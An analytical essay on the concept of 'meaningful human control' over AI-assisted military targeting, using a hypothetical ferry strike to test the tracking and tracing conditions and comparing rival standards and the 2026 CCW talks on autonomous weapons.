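The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" its most influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. A bus driver controls her bus partly because she would brake if a child ran into the road. If the brakes had failed, the bus would no longer respond to that reason for stopping.

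Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their first condition tracking, which requires the whole arrangement of people, software and weapons to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If an army wants to attack a boat because it carries soldiers, the attack should not go ahead once the boat no longer carries them.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what its use may lead to. That person must also be able to see that others could justly hold them responsible for the results. Fischer and Ravizza used the idea of tracing for cases like drunk driving. A man too drunk to steer has no control when he crashes, but we can trace the crash to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

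Neither condition requires someone to approve each attack. An air-defence gun that fires automatically at incoming rockets could satisfy both if engineers had tested it well and its commander knew its limits. An army that has a person approve every attack could still fail both if nobody understood what the software was recommending.

### Three attacks on a ferry

Suppose a missile hits a river ferry during a war and kills 40 passengers. The attacking army uses an AI decision-support system, and an officer approved the strike. There are three versions of what happened.

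In the deliberate attack, a general wants to frighten people into leaving the far bank. The software correctly identifies a civilian ferry and correctly estimates the number of passengers, and he orders the strike because of that estimate.

In the misclassification case, the software labels the ferry a military landing craft because both have a flat ramp at the front. An analyst studies drone footage for ten minutes, but an awning hides the passengers, and she approves the target.

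In the case of the old record, the enemy army used the ferry to carry troops until April, then returned it to its owner. In July the database still lists it as a troop transport. The analyst has twenty seconds and sees only a position and a label.

| | Did the attack follow the commander's reasons? | Did it follow lawful reasons? | Can we trace it to someone who understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate attack** | Yes | No | Yes, to the general |
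| **Misclassification** | No, he wanted to hit a landing craft | No | Yes, if someone knew or could have learned of the weakness |
| **Old record** | No, he wanted to hit a troop transport | No | Probably not to the analyst, but perhaps to whoever set her working conditions |

The general was in full control of the strike when he committed a war crime. His software worked, he understood it, and the missile did what he intended. Better displays, longer reviews and more training would only have made him more effective. Safeguards against him have to give other people some control over him. For example, a lawyer's objection could stop the strike until a higher command has reviewed it, or the system could keep a log he cannot edit.

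The misclassification is harder to judge because tracking depends on how a system generally behaves, so one error does not disprove it. A bus driver who once fails to notice a child still controls her bus. But if the software mistakes one ferry in 15 for a landing craft, it will misidentify about ten a month on a river where it classifies 150 ferries a month, so it tracks the commander's reasons poorly there. The same software might track those reasons well at sea, far from any ferry.

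Whether we can trace the misclassification to someone depends on what happened to the test results. If the commander read about the confusion between ferries and landing craft and used the software on the river anyway, we can trace the deaths to him. If the supplier concealed the tests, we can trace them to the people who did so. We can also trace them to an army that never tested the software, since the condition also covers people who were in a position to find out. Meaningful control here requires testing the software on rivers with ferries and giving the commander the results before he uses it.

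In the case of the old record, the army had formal approval but hardly any control. The attack depended on a database entry that had been out of date since the spring, and the analyst had no way to notice. The person responsible may be the officer who set the twenty-second limit knowing that nobody updated the register. Control would require a recent picture of the ferry, enough time to look at it, and a rule that entries expire unless renewed. Some staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected their software to flag stale intelligence. If so, they misunderstood what it could do, and the tracing condition is meant to rule out that kind of ignorance.

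Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the expert group in March that accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. The old record shows that this is true only if we also consider people other than the one who approved the strike. The analyst had no meaningful control, but the officer who set her working conditions could still be accountable for them.

### Whose reasons should count

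The deliberate attack followed the general's reasons but no lawful ones, so whether it satisfied the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to moral reasons, which suggests that an attack on passengers could never satisfy the condition. On that reading, a machine that carries out massacres as ordered is not under meaningful human control, and a treaty requiring such control would forbid it.

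If a strike had to be lawful to count as under meaningful human control, a general who planned every detail of an unlawful attack could say that it was outside such control. The concept would then fail to identify who is responsible in the easiest case. It would also add little to the law, because we would have to decide whether a strike was lawful before we could tell whether anyone controlled it.

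In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp points out that writers on the subject switch between the reasons people actually act on and the reasons they ought to act on, and he argues for the former. That seems right for assigning blame, because we want to know whose purpose the missile served, and the law can then judge that purpose.

Lawful reasons still matter when an army decides whether to buy a tool. If the software cannot record that a boat carries passengers, a commander who wants to obey the law cannot make it respond to the presence of civilians. So a reviewer should ask whether a commander with lawful reasons could make the system act on them. The general's software would pass this test, because it counted the passengers and would have held fire if he had told it to.

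"The commander's reasons" can also be ambiguous, because armies have many commanders. If the general broke his own army's rules when he attacked the ferry, the strike followed his reasons but not his superiors'. They had lost control of him, even though he still controlled the software. If they had quietly encouraged him, the strike followed their reasons too.

### What the rival standards ask for

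Governments and researchers have proposed several alternatives to meaningful human control. Most are standards for autonomous weapons, and none gives an analyst who has twenty seconds to review a target a legal right to more time.

| Standard | What it asks for | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version)** | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the US military | Apparently not, if the software is separate from the weapon |
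| **Red Cross proposal (August 2026)** | Human judgement and control, predictable effects and limits on targets | None; a proposal for a treaty | No |
| **CCW experts' text (September 2026)** | Control and human judgement sufficient to comply with the law | None | No |
| **Meaningful human command** | A commander who sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk | None; an academic proposal | Possibly |

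The US government told the expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. It also said that an officer can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. An autonomous weapon that misidentified the ferry as a landing craft could still meet these requirements if it had passed its tests and an officer had a good reason to send it to the river.

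The update of the directive ordered in June was due by 3 September, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter and more specific rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and proposes another on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before a strike, a change that an autonomous weapon might not detect.

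Under that rule, no army could send an autonomous weapon to attack the ferry because troops had once used it. The rule would be less effective at preventing an attack caused by the misclassification, since a landing craft is military by nature and the software classified the ferry as one. It would not help if an analyst approved the strike, because the ICRC's proposal covers only autonomous weapons.

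The expert group adopted its own non-binding text by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which were requirements for how the weapons operate in the draft that the ICRC had supported a month earlier.

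Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, later told diplomats that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to an automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That keeps part of the tracing condition. But "can be understood" does not specify who must understand the weapon, while tracing requires a particular person who understands it and knows that he may have to answer for it.

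States also disagree about how much the reference to control adds. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should decide on its own methods of control. The United States had also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye said that the reference creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

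The text is more precise about which weapons it covers. Before the group adopted it, in den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the definition would cover a weapon that can find and attack targets alone, even if its crew normally approves each shot. He added that it covers a system that chooses for itself which objects to attack within a category. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would probably qualify if its operators chose only the petrol station and the software chose the propane tank. Software like Maven would not qualify, because it cannot attack anything.

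Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, researchers in Australia, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" is the wrong word. It suggests close supervision of fairly simple machines, which they think would hold back more capable ones. They start from mission command, the philosophy of many Western armies, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. They believe people should increasingly command machines in a similar way.

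The idea helps assign responsibility because it draws attention to the senior officers who set goals and limits, rather than to the last person who pressed a button. But mission command works because subordinates understand what their commander wants and can refuse an unlawful order. A lieutenant told to stop boats from crossing a river would know that the general did not mean the school ferry, or would ask. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

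Their paper is mainly about robots and autonomous systems, but its definition of AI includes software that only gives commanders a picture of the situation, so the idea would extend easily to decision support. A commander would then have to answer for the number of targets he demanded and the time he allowed for each.

Governments may feel little public pressure to regulate decision support. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, while respondents distinguished much less between the other uses.

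### What the review conference decided

The expert group could only make recommendations. The CCW's member states had to decide what to do with them at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two competing timetables. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the CCW committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

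The conference also needed consensus, so a majority was not enough. It ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement that government experts would spend two more years developing an instrument. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

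Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Austria had warned in September that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

The decision is progress, since the talks had previously produced only a list of possible elements. But it imposes no new duty on any army, and the work could continue until late 2028 without creating one. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, the tools used in Gaza and Iran might remain subject only to the existing law of war even if the talks fully succeed.

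### Whether the phrase is too vague

The best reason to drop the term "meaningful human control" is that states can endorse it while disagreeing about what it requires. An army that gives analysts twenty seconds to approve a strike can call their control meaningful, and the term is too vague for anyone to prove it wrong. It may also do harm if an army uses the approval to shift blame to the analyst. Lawyers who want to drop the term add that the law already prohibits attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions. They see no reason to ask how much control someone had if a weapon reliably complies with those rules, and they don't accept meaningful control as an excuse for breaking them.

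One way to make "meaningful" precise is to score human control numerically. Nayak and colleagues score autonomous cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on the state's ability to understand the weapon (25 per cent of the total), predict its actions (25 per cent), override it (30 per cent), intervene in time (10 per cent) and audit it afterwards (10 per cent). A weapon that left no time to intervene but scored perfectly on everything else would get 0.90. That is above the threshold of 0.875 that they calculate for a target with an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, even though such a target should not be attacked at all.

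Because a good total can hide a serious failure, Nayak and colleagues also require a separate check of each score. They describe the weights as illustrative, so a precise total can still depend on choices as debatable as the meaning of "meaningful". Their measure excludes any system in which a person authorises each action, so it would not help the analyst either.

Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that a standard can be vague in general and still rule out the worst cases. She accepted that states supported the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because they had not agreed on its meaning, but she thought some imprecision was useful in a rule for new technology. Under her approach, existing humanitarian law would provide the minimum, so no state could use the phrase to justify weaker protection for civilians.

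The law of war already relies on terms as imprecise as "meaningful". Nobody can say exactly when civilian harm becomes "excessive", but killing thirty neighbours to kill one sentry almost certainly is. Similarly, people can disagree about whether an analyst needs five minutes or fifteen to review a ferry as a possible target, and still agree that twenty seconds looking at a label is too little.

The objection does show that the phrase is not enough by itself. In September, negotiators kept the general reference to human control but dropped the references to predictability and traceability. States that dislike the specific duties can accept the general one. For decision-support tools, a useful minimum would be to give the approver evidence that does not come from the software, time to examine it and authority to refuse, and to tell the approver's commander about the software's known weaknesses.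 An army could test whether it meets that minimum by adding a few ferries to the analysts' list of landing craft. If the analysts approve nearly all the ferries, the army should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
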